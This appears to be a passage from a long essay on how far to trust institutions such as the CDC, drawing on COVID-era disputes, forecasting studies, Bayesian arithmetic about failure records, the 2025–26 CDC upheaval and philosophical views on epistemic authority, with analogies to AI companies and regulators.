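Van Nostrand later checked how the complaints had held up. Five described things that had already happened, and no new information had contradicted them. The other three concerned matters that were uncertain at the time. She judged that the CDC had been right about packages, that she and Babcock had been right about masks, and that the claim about quarantine was too vague to settle. The five descriptions are good evidence that careful amateurs can catch an agency's mistakes. The other three are the closest thing in the post to a test of judgement, and neither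 side did better on them. Van Nostrand was also assessing her own work, and the later mask trials support a smaller benefit than her confidence suggests. She wished afterwards that she had written down firm predictions.

David Manheim, a LessWrong member who works on public policy and biosecurity, had objected to the post as soon as it appeared. He argued that it attacked the credibility of the only institution able to respond to the epidemic, just as the public was deciding what to do. He defended the mask advice because hospitals were short of masks. He also thought some of the criticisms were unfair, and complained that the writers alone had weighed the danger of publishing, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Another reader feared that people who lost faith in the CDC would later refuse a vaccine.

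Other members answered that the general public does not read LessWrong. When Manheim pointed out that its posts sometimes go viral, one of them agreed and suggested adding a disclaimer to any post that did. Others argued that the CDC was itself misleading people in ways that could lead to deaths, and said they would gladly support it once it gave better advice.

Nobody measured whether the post changed anyone's trust in the CDC, so neither side could show that it did harm or good. They were also partly answering different questions, since Van Nostrand and Babcock mainly asked whether to believe the CDC, while Manheim asked what to publish during an emergency. Criticism can be accurate and still do damage, so the risk of damage is not evidence that the criticism is wrong.

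### Gregory Lewis on amateur epidemiology

Gregory Lewis, an Oxford biosecurity researcher trained in medicine and public health, gave a mixed assessment of effective altruists in a podcast interview released on 17 April 2020. He said many of those he knew had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" in recognizing the threat, especially compared with other non-experts. But he found much of their later discussion so careless and overconfident that he considered distancing himself from the movement.

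His main complaint was that they had skipped the textbooks. For example, several people had worked out for themselves why dividing deaths by cases gives the wrong death rate during an epidemic. Suppose cases double every five days and patients who die do so 15 days after diagnosis. Cases will have grown eightfold by then, so dividing today's deaths by today's cases makes the disease look eight times less deadly than it is among diagnosed patients. Missing the mild cases makes it look deadlier. Barnett had not known which error was larger, and he later concluded that it was the missing cases.

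Lewis also defended the British government's scientific advisers. After reading their released papers, he judged that they had been weeks ahead of the effective altruists in the questions they considered. He accepted that the amateurs might turn out to be right to oppose the government's early strategy, but compared this to a stopped clock showing the right time. That is a fair point about the amateurs' reasoning, but the bloggers who influenced Cummings were urging speed, and the advisers' more sophisticated papers had not yet led to faster action.

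Lewis leaned slightly towards medical masks for the public but worried that cloth masks might do harm. He cited a randomized trial in which health workers wearing cloth masks did worse than a control group, many of whom wore medical masks. A reader later said that following Lewis's advice would have made people more likely to catch COVID than following the people he criticized. The trials don't show whether that is true. The Bangladesh trial found no clear benefit from cloth masks, which supports his doubts, but his fear of harm rested partly on the belief that the virus spread mostly by contact.

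By December 2025 Lewis had become less sure that the pandemic was a good example for his argument that people should be modest about their own opinions, though he still agreed with it. He could recall "plenty of egregious misses" by public health experts, and some of his own. He was fairly confident that rationalists and effective altruists had done better than the general population, but not that they had done better than the authorities. Some rationalists and effective altruists had disinfected their groceries and put copper tape on surfaces, but he guessed that as a group they had corrected their views on transmission before most of public health did. He also said that such comparisons persuade nobody, because each side contains thousands of people and anyone can compare one side's best comments with the other's worst policies.

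### The AstraZeneca pauses

In March 2021 several European countries stopped giving the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots. On 18 March Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly COVID summaries many rationalists relied on, called the pauses "ludicrously stupid" and insisted that the vaccine did not cause clots at all. Vaccinated people were having no more clots overall than would be expected without the vaccine. He thought officials had checked so many conditions and groups of people that they were bound to find something. This is a real danger, because if scientists run 20 independent tests for side effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one.

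Mowshowitz also argued that even if the vaccine had caused all 39 clots then reported, and all had been fatal, that would be about one death per 250,000 doses, far less than the danger from COVID.

On the same day the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released figures that his first argument could not explain. Among people under 50, it would have expected about 1.35 cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, and doctors had reported 12. If the vaccine were harmless and the expected number correct, the chance of seeing so many would be less than one in ten million. The EMA still advised countries to use the vaccine, and most resumed. In April it decided to list unusual clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect, as Geddes (2021) explained in *What is the blood clotting disorder the AstraZeneca vaccine has been linked to?*

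Scandinavian data strengthened the case against Mowshowitz. The BMJ's *Thrombosis and bleeding after the Oxford-AstraZeneca covid-19 vaccination* (2021) discussed a study in which Anton Pottegård and colleagues followed about 280,000 vaccinated people in Denmark and Norway. They expected 30 clots in the veins and found 59. Norwegian doctors also reported five cases of the new syndrome, three of them fatal, among roughly 130,000 vaccinated people. Three deaths among that many people is almost six times the death rate Mowshowitz had offered as a worst case.

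His argument about the harm of delay was better supported, at least for older people. Full Fact's *What's going on with the AstraZeneca vaccine?* used estimates from the Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at Cambridge. When little virus was circulating, vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent about 0.8 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause about 1.1 of the clots. For people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clots. Pausing the vaccine for everyone was therefore very harmful during a surge, but a country could sensibly give young people a different vaccine if it had one. Denmark, which had few cases and other vaccines on order, dropped AstraZeneca altogether in April.

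Mowshowitz had sided with the EMA against national governments, so someone deferring to the authorities could have reached the same policy. His mistake was to treat a doubtful causal claim as settled, as the WHO did when it denied airborne spread.

### Forecasts scored against results

A forecasting study fixes its questions before anyone knows the answers, which avoids endless arguments over selected examples. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four quantities, including how many people in Britain would die of COVID that year. For each quantity, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

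The experts did better than the public, but not well. Their median forecast was 30,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 75,000. Only 44% of their ranges contained the right answer, compared with 12% of the public's. Among the members of the public who were best with numbers, the share was still only 16%. General numeracy was a poor substitute for expertise here, though the study did not test people who had spent months reading about the virus. The results also suggest that anyone relying on these experts should have widened the experts' ranges considerably.

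The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which worked with the CDC, tested many more forecasts. Estee Cramer and colleagues compared 27 models that regularly predicted weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. A third of the models failed to beat a simple baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay at about the latest level. The most consistently accurate forecasts came from an ensemble that combined predictions from dozens of groups each week. Individual models did well in some places and months and badly in others, so it was difficult to pick the best one in advance.

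The Hub accepted forecasts from universities, companies and independent researchers. One of its more successful early contributors was Youyang Gu, a data scientist with no background in epidemiology who built his model alone. He is a better example of a successful outsider than most bloggers because every week he published numbers that anyone could check. But the CDC posted his forecasts alongside the others, so readers didn't have to choose between him and the institution.

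### Forecasts of AI progress

On AI itself, expertise helped somewhat, but even the experts underestimated how fast the field would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier competitions. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions, and across all subjects it found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

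Both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and experts had given 24.6%. One of those results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

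These results are a reason to be wary of deferring to general forecasting skill on a subject that is changing quickly. They are a weaker reason for alignment researchers to trust their own predictions. The tournament's experts did somewhat better, though still poorly, and about two in five of them had attended an effective altruism event, so they overlapped with the researchers' own community. Accuracy on the short-term questions also had little relation to how likely participants thought AI was to cause human extinction, so a good record of predicting next year's test scores doesn't show whose long-term fears are right.

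Forecasters have continued to revise their expectations, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting rapid progress, moved its dates earlier. Everyone who wrote its update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the writer with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

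AI systems have also become a serious alternative to human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, they had led by about 20. A researcher who doubts an agency's forecast can now check it against an AI system's as well as their own, though the Metaculus comparison covers only questions that resolve within months.

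## Turning a list of failures into an estimate of reliability

People tend to remember the health agencies' mistakes better than their successes, and some concluded from a short list of failures alone that the institutions were unreliable. Arithmetic can partly determine how much such a list should change someone's view.

The standard method is Bayesian updating. An observer starts with prior odds, which compare how likely two hypotheses are before seeing the evidence. For each piece of evidence, the observer then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

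### Three failures, counted three ways

In a simple model, every health agency is either sound or poor. A sound agency gets 20% of its decisions wrong, and a poor one gets 50% wrong. An observer starts out 80% confident that a particular agency is sound, then hears of three failures.

A poor agency is 2.5 times as likely as a sound one to get any given decision wrong (0.5/0.2). If the three failures are independent, together they favour "poor" by 2.5³, or about 15.6 to 1. Dividing the prior odds of 4 to 1 that the agency is sound by 15.6 gives odds of 0.256 to 1, so the probability that it is sound falls from 80% to about 20% (0.256/1.256).

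This calculation treats the failures as a random sample of the agency's decisions, but the observer heard about them because they went wrong, just as a contaminated test kit makes the news when a working one wouldn't. Suppose people notice 90% of failures but only 30% of successes. In 100 decisions, a sound agency makes 20 mistakes, of which people notice 18, and 80 good decisions, of which they notice 24. Mistakes are then 18 of the 42 decisions people notice, or 43%. For a poor agency, they are 45 of 60, or 75%. Each noticed failure therefore multiplies the odds that the agency is poor by only 1.75 (0.75/0.43). Three of them multiply the odds by 1.75³, or about 5.4, which leaves about a 43% chance that the agency is sound.

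The failures may not be independent either. If one cause produced all three, the second and third add almost no evidence beyond the first. Counting them as a single failure gives odds of 4/1.75, or 2.29 to 1, and a probability of about 70%. Real cases usually fall between full independence and a single shared cause. For example, the contamination and the design flaw in the CDC's test kit both got past the same weak quality control, so listing them separately would count much of the same weakness twice. The mask advice had other causes and should be listed separately.

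Failures that share a cause are weaker evidence about the agency in general, but more failures are likely wherever that cause still operates. If the lack of one procedure has spoiled three products, it will probably spoil a fourth unless somebody adds the procedure.

The estimate should also include successes. With the same noticing rates, good decisions make up 57% of what people hear about a sound agency and 25% of what they hear about a poor one. One noticed success therefore favours "sound" by about 2.29 to 1, which more than cancels one noticed failure and would raise the 43% to 63%. A noticed success counts for this much because people notice few successes. A success as famous as the COVID vaccines counts for less. If people would have noticed the result either way, the ratio is only 1.6 (0.8/0.5), and the 43% rises to 54%.

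Nearly every input in this example is a guess. The observer knows that three failures happened, but not the two error rates, the prior odds, the shares of successes and failures that people notice, or the number of separate causes. Real agencies also differ by degrees instead of coming in two types. Different guesses give very different answers. With even prior odds, the three results would be 6%, 16% and 36% instead of 20%, 43% and 70%. If people notice 60% of successes, the middle result falls from 43% to 27%. So someone who thought poorly of governments before the pandemic, as Wei Dai did, can end up far from someone who thought well of them, although both have read the same record and done the arithmetic correctly.

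A plain count of failures makes an agency look worse than it is if failures are easier to notice than successes, or if some of them share causes. Correcting for either raises the estimate of the agency's reliability, though by how much is less certain.

Choosing the decisions before looking at how they turned out is a better remedy than guessing at what people notice. One could, for instance, take every piece of guidance an agency issued in a given month. Suppose such a list has 20 independent decisions, 6 of them wrong. The 14 successes favour "sound" by 1.6¹⁴ and the 6 failures favour "poor" by 2.5⁶, so together they favour "sound" by about 2.95 to 1. That raises the observer's original 80% to 92%, although the list contains twice as many failures as before. Audits and public inquiries seldom provide such a list. Auditors examined the CDC's first test kit, for example, because it had failed.

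### Bad decisions and bad luck

The example counts mistaken decisions, but outsiders mostly see results, and a decision that was reasonable given what was known at the time can still turn out badly. Suppose good decisions turn out badly 20% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time. A sound agency would then get bad results in 28% of cases (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6), and a poor one in 40%. A bad result therefore favours the agency being poor by only 1.43 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 for a known mistake. After three independent bad results, the agency would still have a 58% chance of being sound, even before any correction for visibility.

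Most people don't discount results in this way. Psychologists call the habit of rating the same decision lower when it happened to turn out badly outcome bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) tested it on 692 people online, repeating a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey that had only 20 participants. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. In one version, his physician decided to go ahead and the operation succeeded. In another, the physician made the same decision and the operation failed.

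Participants rated the physician's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Both versions of the text stated the risk, so the failure gave participants no new information about whether operating had been wise.

Other participants read that the patient had made the decision himself. The averages were then 1.76 after success and 0.90 after failure, a smaller gap than when the physician decided. Health agencies, like the physician, take risks on behalf of other people, so people may judge their failures more harshly too, though the experiment did not test institutions.

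The 44 participants who said outcomes shouldn't count still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96). The size of this effect is uncertain because the group is small, and the study used only one scenario. Nobody rated the decision without hearing the outcome, so the study can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

Ignoring results altogether would be a mistake. Readers of the bypass story knew the odds, but the public usually doesn't know what an agency knew when it made a decision. In that case, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, though weaker evidence than it seems.

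Hindsight bias causes a related problem. People who know what happened overestimate how easily anyone could have predicted it, so they blame officials for missing signs that were faint at the time. The best protection against both biases is a document written before the result, such as a forecast, a warning or the minutes of a meeting. By this standard, Britain's shortage of gowns reflects a bad decision, because the advice to buy them came before anyone had heard of the virus.

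### From a health agency to an AI company

Alignment researchers usually want to know whether to trust an AI company's review committee, a university or a government regulator of AI. A health agency's record is evidence about these institutions only to the extent that they share the causes of its failures.

Suppose three failures have lowered an observer's trust in the agency from 80% to 43%, and the observer would otherwise trust an AI company at 80% too. Suppose also that the company has a one in four chance of sharing whatever makes the agency sound or poor, and that otherwise the agency's record has no bearing on it. The observer's trust in the company should then be 0.25 × 43% + 0.75 × 80%, or about 71%. The one in four figure is another guess, but an observer can improve it by looking at particular causes.

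One cause of failure is monopoly, as with America's single authorized coronavirus test. An AI regulator would probably have the same kind of legal monopoly. A company's publication committee has a smaller one, over what the company's own staff publish. Academic science is different, because an author can send a rejected paper to another journal and no university has to follow another's mistakes. The testing failure is therefore better evidence about regulators than about academic science.

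Blame avoidance also affects AI companies, but there it can produce the opposite mistake. A regulator that approves a harmful product can expect hearings and headlines, while people harmed by a delay often never learn that it harmed them, so officials have a reason to be slow. An AI company's managers face customers and investors who complain about delay, and rivals who profit from it, so releasing a system too early may be safer for their careers. Someone who learned from 2020 that institutions are too cautious could therefore watch for the wrong error at an AI company.

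Untested plans, like Britain's emergency contracts for protective equipment, are the easiest of these causes to check for. An AI company's written procedure for withdrawing a dangerous system may also be untested, and a researcher can ask when staff last rehearsed it and what went wrong.

Other differences weaken the comparison. Health agencies had weeks to act, while a committee judging a research paper can usually take longer. Rohin Shah made this point about the pandemic analogy in general. The agencies also spoke to whole populations, and slanted their advice on masks partly because they feared a shortage. A committee that answers to a few hundred specialists has less reason to simplify, and the specialists can check its reasoning.

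Feedback can also be slower for AI institutions. During the pandemic, daily infection counts exposed some official errors within weeks. It may take years to find out whether an AI company judged the long-term dangers of its systems correctly. The pandemic is therefore a poorer guide to how such a company will perform, but this doesn't make the company more trustworthy, since its mistakes may last longer.

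The health agencies' record is probably most informative about a national regulator with sole power to approve products, less so about an AI company and least about a university. It is still a substitute for direct evidence. A researcher would learn more about a company from even a few of its own past decisions, picked without regard to how they turned out, than from the CDC's test kit.

### When a record expires

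An institution's track record can also stop applying to it, because the record reflects the people who made the judgements and the procedures they followed. Both can change while the institution keeps its name and legal duties, as happened at the CDC in 2025.

An independent panel of experts had usually written the CDC's vaccine recommendations after reviewing the medical evidence, and the director then signed them off (*New CDC director faces first major test before she even begins work*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, became health secretary in 2025. Within months he dismissed every panel member and appointed replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics (Brown, 2026, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*). That September the new panel recommended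 against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*).

The CDC's leadership and staff changed as well. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as director in 2025, and the administration removed her in less than a month. Officials said she was not aligned with the president's agenda, while CIDRAP attributes her removal to her refusal to automatically approve Kennedy's vaccine policies. By August 2026 the agency had lost more than 3,000 employees, over a quarter of its workforce, according to the Associated Press' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026). Political appointees with little or no training in medicine or public health had staffed the front office.

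The agency's statements soon changed too. In November 2025 it rewrote a web page where it had long said that studies showed "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism. The agency's own scientists were stunned, according to the liberal news site National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). In January 2026 the acting director announced a cut in the number of vaccines the agency recommended for all children.

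The government argued that the cut would bring the United States into line with Denmark, another rich country. The comparison is fair to raise, since a country that recommends more vaccines than another healthy country should be able to explain why. Techdirt, a blog hostile to Kennedy, relayed a Danish official's answer that Denmark has free health care for everyone and sees fewer serious cases of the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. An expert panel could have weighed these arguments, but Techdirt found no sign that even Kennedy's new panel had asked for the change.

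In March a federal court suspended the new schedule because the department had not followed administrative procedure law. The court found that Kennedy had also failed to follow that law when he formed the panel. The government appealed. In July the panel still lacked enough members to vote, according to CIDRAP's *Still no ACIP quorum, collapsing lawsuits, and vaccine questions answered*.

President Trump then tried to change the schedule by executive order. In June he ordered the CDC to "realign" its childhood recommendations, and on 10 August he issued another order endorsing 11 vaccines. The existing schedule protects children against 18 diseases. One vaccine can cover several diseases, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the August order would clearly shorten the list. It binds only federal employees, and New York's health officials said they would not follow it. A week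 later the American Academy of Pediatrics updated *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026), its guide for parents to a schedule that it approves itself and bases on continuing review of the latest data. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that by late September the CDC had almost stopped making decisions on vaccine recommendations.

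Parents had good reason to trust the CDC on childhood vaccines in 2019 because of its panel of experts and how that panel reviewed evidence. That panel is gone, so the same reasoning now favours trusting the academy over the CDC. John Snyder, a Massachusetts paediatrician who had turned to the CDC for current research for 30 years, told Brown that the agency had become "a completely unreputable source of information".

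Supporters of the changes can reply that an elected government is entitled to choose its own advisers and to decide how much weight to give personal freedom. In its *Request for Information* (2026), HHS asked for public comments on whether vaccine recommendations should start from a presumption in favour of "individual autonomy and religious freedom". The supporters' reply is a serious argument about who should decide, and about practical deference, but it gives no reason to think the new panel's factual claims are as likely to be true as the old panel's.

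Snyder's verdict on the whole agency may be too broad. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer had 95% confidence in the old CDC and would have 50% confidence in an unknown new team. If losing a quarter of the staff means a one in four chance that a typical department now works like a new team, confidence in that department should fall to 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 84%. Confidence in the vaccine advice should fall to 50% because the whole panel changed, and then further because of the autism page and the court's ruling. A doctor could reasonably keep using the CDC's outbreak counts while ignoring its vaccine schedule.

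Records of failure go out of date in the same way. After its test kit failed, the CDC set up a review board, which made that failure a weaker guide to how the next kit would perform. But so many staff have left since then that anyone relying on the reform should check whether the board still does its work.

Judging the CDC's new leaders by what happens to children's health also risks outcome bias. New York had declared a measles emergency by mid-October 2026, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. That may not reflect on the new leaders, because New York had refused to follow the August order and outbreaks have many causes. The dismissal of the panel and the court's findings about procedure are better evidence, and they were available months earlier.

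Erica Schwartz, whom the Senate confirmed as director on 5 August by 51 votes to 44, promised senators "radical transparency" and said she would never betray the science. Her promise is weaker evidence than what she does about the August order. The same applies when an AI company replaces the head of its safety committee. A researcher who trusted the old committee should find out how many of its members remain, whether they can still block a release, and whether they have done so since the change.

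## Choosing how to weigh an institution's judgement against one's own

A researcher who has estimated how reliable an institution is still has to decide what to believe when they disagree. Suppose a government agency that tests AI models predicts that criminals will use 6 of every 100 newly published techniques for defeating a model's safety training. A researcher who studies such techniques predicts 10. The agency has usually been more accurate than the researcher, but it recently made a serious public mistake. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such disagreements. The rules differ mainly over how the researcher should treat their own reasons after learning the agency's prediction.

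### Letting the agency's judgement replace one's own

Linda Zagzebski, who published an influential book on intellectual authority in 2012, defends the preemption view, which holds that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim in question. The researcher would believe the figure of 6 because the agency believes it, and the evidence for 10 would play no part, though the researcher need not forget it. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. Drivers who accept the law's authority still know that they are in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but they stop because the law requires it, without weighing those other reasons.

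On Zagzebski's account, people may treat the agency as an authority only if they have judged, as carefully as they can, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the question out themselves. An official title is not enough for preemption to apply.

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the researcher gets 30% wrong, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree about 34 times, and the agency will be right in 27 of those cases. A researcher who gives the agency's answers some extra weight, but still keeps their own in a random half of the disagreements, will make about 20 mistakes, compared with 10 if they always accept the agency's answer.

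Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern and predict green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Both examples assume that the researcher cannot tell which of the agency's answers are wrong. Lackey objects that a better policy is to follow the authority except when one knows it is mistaken. A preemptionist can reply that anyone who can reliably spot the agency's mistakes on a question is not its inferior on that question, so the rule never applied there. This reply saves the rule but makes it harder to use, because the researcher must first work out where the agency is superior.

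Lackey also points out that Raz's argument supports following the authority, which does not require setting one's own reasons aside. A researcher could still consider all of their own reasons, give the agency's view enough weight to always outweigh them, and make the same number of mistakes as someone who set those reasons aside.

### Corrupt and absurd authorities

Lackey defends the total evidence view, on which an expert's statement is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial. Jurors often hear experts from both sides, and nobody tells them to adopt an expert's conclusion.

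Lackey's main objection to preemption is that it leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are the best guides to the truth, because the group also shaped that person's standards. Under preemption, it would then be rational to believe whatever the leaders teach. Her later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, adds the danger of experts who exploit other people's trust.

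An authority can also give absurd advice, as when a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that this is too many pills than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey doubts that preemptionists can explain how the patient notices the problem. The advice looks absurd only when the patient compares it with everything else they know about pills, which, she writes, "just sounds like weighing". Preemption is no more helpful when two authorities conflict, as the US health department and the FDA did in August 2020 over tests that laboratories developed themselves.

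Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have defended preemption against such objections. They argue that a claim falls outside an authority's field once other people can check it at least as well as the authority can. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes their example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. Someone who looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing can trust that observation over the prediction. But Jäger finds it odd that the astronomer would also lose authority when the prediction is correct, because someone who sees the comet has used an equally good method.

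Grundmann has another defence that is more useful to an outsider. He lists evidence that an outsider can use to defeat an expert's claim without knowing the expert's subject: other authorities disagree, the expert has made a logical mistake, or the claim implies something false in another field. In *Preemptive Authority*, he argues that a claim is not defeated just because it sounds outrageous, since some outrageous claims are true. In January 2020, for instance, many people would have found it outrageous to predict 1.8 million COVID deaths by the end of the year.

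By early July 2020, all three kinds of evidence counted against the WHO's denial of airborne spread. Hundreds of scientists disagreed with it, the WHO had treated a lack of reported cases as proof, and the physics of small particles contradicted the five-micron boundary. An outsider could have rejected the denial without claiming to know more about infection than the WHO did. Jäger warns that people in a thoroughly corrupt society may have none of these kinds of evidence. He also notes that racist leaders would not count as authorities if the term required them to actually know more, but that definition does not help people who have already chosen the wrong leaders.

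Another of Lackey's objections concerns what happens after a public failure. People who rely completely on an authority have little reason to collect evidence, hear opposing views or think a question through. If they later lose confidence in the authority, they have almost nothing to fall back on. Preemption can therefore work well for years and still leave people badly prepared when the authority fails. This is a strong reason for researchers to keep forming their own estimates, even while they defer to the agency's.

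### Asking the agency to explain itself

Christoph Jäger thinks both sides pay too little attention to understanding. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and proposes a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority helps people see which of their own reasons are good, how much each one matters and where they have gone wrong. Good teachers do this, and few want pupils to just replace their own reasons with the teacher's opinion.

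An agency that worked this way would show the researcher how it arrived at 6. It might explain that the researcher had counted techniques that criminals tried but could not get to work. The researcher might then come down to 6 too, and would know what to look for next time.

Jäger's approach also handles agreement better. Suppose the researcher and the agency had both predicted 6. Preemption would require the researcher to set aside good reasons for a belief just after the agency had confirmed it. According to Jäger, the philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues that a separate supporting reason can make a claim more probable than it would be on an authority's word alone. Preemptionists answer that the authority has probably considered the same reason already, so adding it would count it twice. Which side is right depends on how much evidence the researcher and the agency share.

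Authorities do not always explain themselves. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, and flew off without answering when Bocheński asked why. Bocheński did as he was told. This practical deference was sensible because the instructor knew the route by heart, but Bocheński learned nothing from it about whether his calculation was wrong.

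Lackey thinks experts should be able to answer questions about what they assert. She imagines a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a colleague read the scans and told her so. The specialist knows the diagnosis is correct but cannot explain it, so Lackey thinks she should not state it flatly as an expert. An agency's spokesperson is often in the same position.

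In an emergency, officials may not have time to explain everything, and much of the public could not follow a technical explanation. Alignment researchers are specialists, so they can reasonably ask an agency or a company's review committee for more than its conclusion. They should still check the conclusion against other evidence, because a clear explanation can be wrong.

### Working out the weights

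The total evidence view does not by itself settle how much weight the agency deserves. If both parties give a number, a standard formula from statistics can do so. It assumes that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that errors in each direction cancel out on average, and that the two parties' errors are independent. Let *r* be the researcher's typical error and *a* the agency's, both measured as standard deviations. If the researcher's estimate gets weight *w* and the agency's gets 1 − *w*, the expected squared error of the combination is

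*w*²*r*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*²

and this is smallest when

*w* = *a*² / (*a*² + *r*²).

Suppose the researcher's typical error is 2 and the agency's is 1. The researcher's view then gets 1/(1 + 4), or 20% of the weight, and the combined prediction is 6.8 techniques in every 100. Its typical error is about 0.89, slightly lower than the agency's. A less reliable person's view can therefore improve a more reliable prediction, which the strict version of Raz's argument rules out. But Raz was right to worry about people who overrate themselves. If the researcher gave their own view more than 40% of the weight, the result would be less accurate than the agency's figure alone. An even split, for example, would have a typical error of about 1.12.

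If the agency's public failures raise the estimate of its typical error to 1.5, the researcher's share rises to 2.25/6.25, or 36%, and the combined prediction rises to about 7.4. The agency still gets 64% of the weight. The researcher's view would deserve more than half only if the agency's typical error exceeded 2. At exactly 2, the two would get equal weight, as the usual argument for modesty towards one's peers recommends.

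The researcher and the agency probably read many of the same reports, so their errors will tend to go in the same direction. If *c* is the correlation between their errors, the best weight for the researcher becomes

*w* = (*a*² − *car*) / (*a*² + *r*² − 2*car*).

If the researcher's typical error is 2, the institution's is 1.5, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the researcher's estimate gets a weight of 0.75/3.25, or about 23%, and the combined prediction is 6.9. Combining the estimates now reduces the typical error only slightly, from 1.5 to about 1.44.

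With the original errors of 2 and 1, the same correlation makes the top of the fraction 1 − 1 = 0, so the researcher's view gets no weight. Preemption then gives exactly the right answer, and the worry about counting the same evidence twice is justified. Preemption works less well when the researcher has more independent evidence or the agency becomes less reliable.

In this example, the researcher should therefore defer less to the agency after its failure, but still give its judgement more weight than their own. This result depends on error figures that the researcher has to estimate, and people are especially likely to underestimate their own errors. Even the British experts who forecast COVID deaths in April 2020 were far too sure of their figures. If the researcher's true typical error is 3 instead of 2, their own judgement should get 20% of the weight after the agency's failure, not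 36%, even if the researcher's and agency's errors are independent.

The formula also needs a correction if the agency's estimates are consistently too high or too low. An agency that wants to prevent panic, for example, may regularly understate a danger. If its figures have been too low by 2 on average, the researcher should adjust its estimate from 6 to 8 before applying the weights.

Weighing the two figures also works poorly when the researcher knows something important that the agency does not. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) recommends treating a trusted adviser as a "guru", which means adopting the view one would expect the adviser to hold after seeing one's extra evidence. A researcher who alone knows that a technique works on every major model should ask what the agency would predict if it knew this too. Telling the agency is usually better than guessing its response.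 The FDA, for example, relaxed its testing rule soon after it learned how few laboratories were using the CDC's kit.

### When to let the agency decide

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, start from decisions. On their account, people defer to an expert if they would rather base any decision on the expert's probabilities than on their own. They proved that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

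E<sub>π</sub>(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Here *X* is any uncertain quantity, such as the number of techniques that criminals will use, and *t* is any threshold. E(*X*) is the expert's estimate, E<sub>π</sub> is one's own estimate, and the vertical bar means "given that". If the researcher totally trusts the agency, learning that its estimate is at least 6 makes the researcher's own estimate at least 6. For trust on a single question, learning that the agency's estimate is at most 6 must also make the researcher's at most 6.

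An older rule, Reflection, requires people to copy the expert's probabilities exactly. It fails when experts are unsure of their own reliability. Suppose a panel is only 70% confident that it is the best judge of some question. Someone who assumes the panel is the best judge must be certain of that under the assumption. But copying the panel would make them only 70% sure, which contradicts that certainty.

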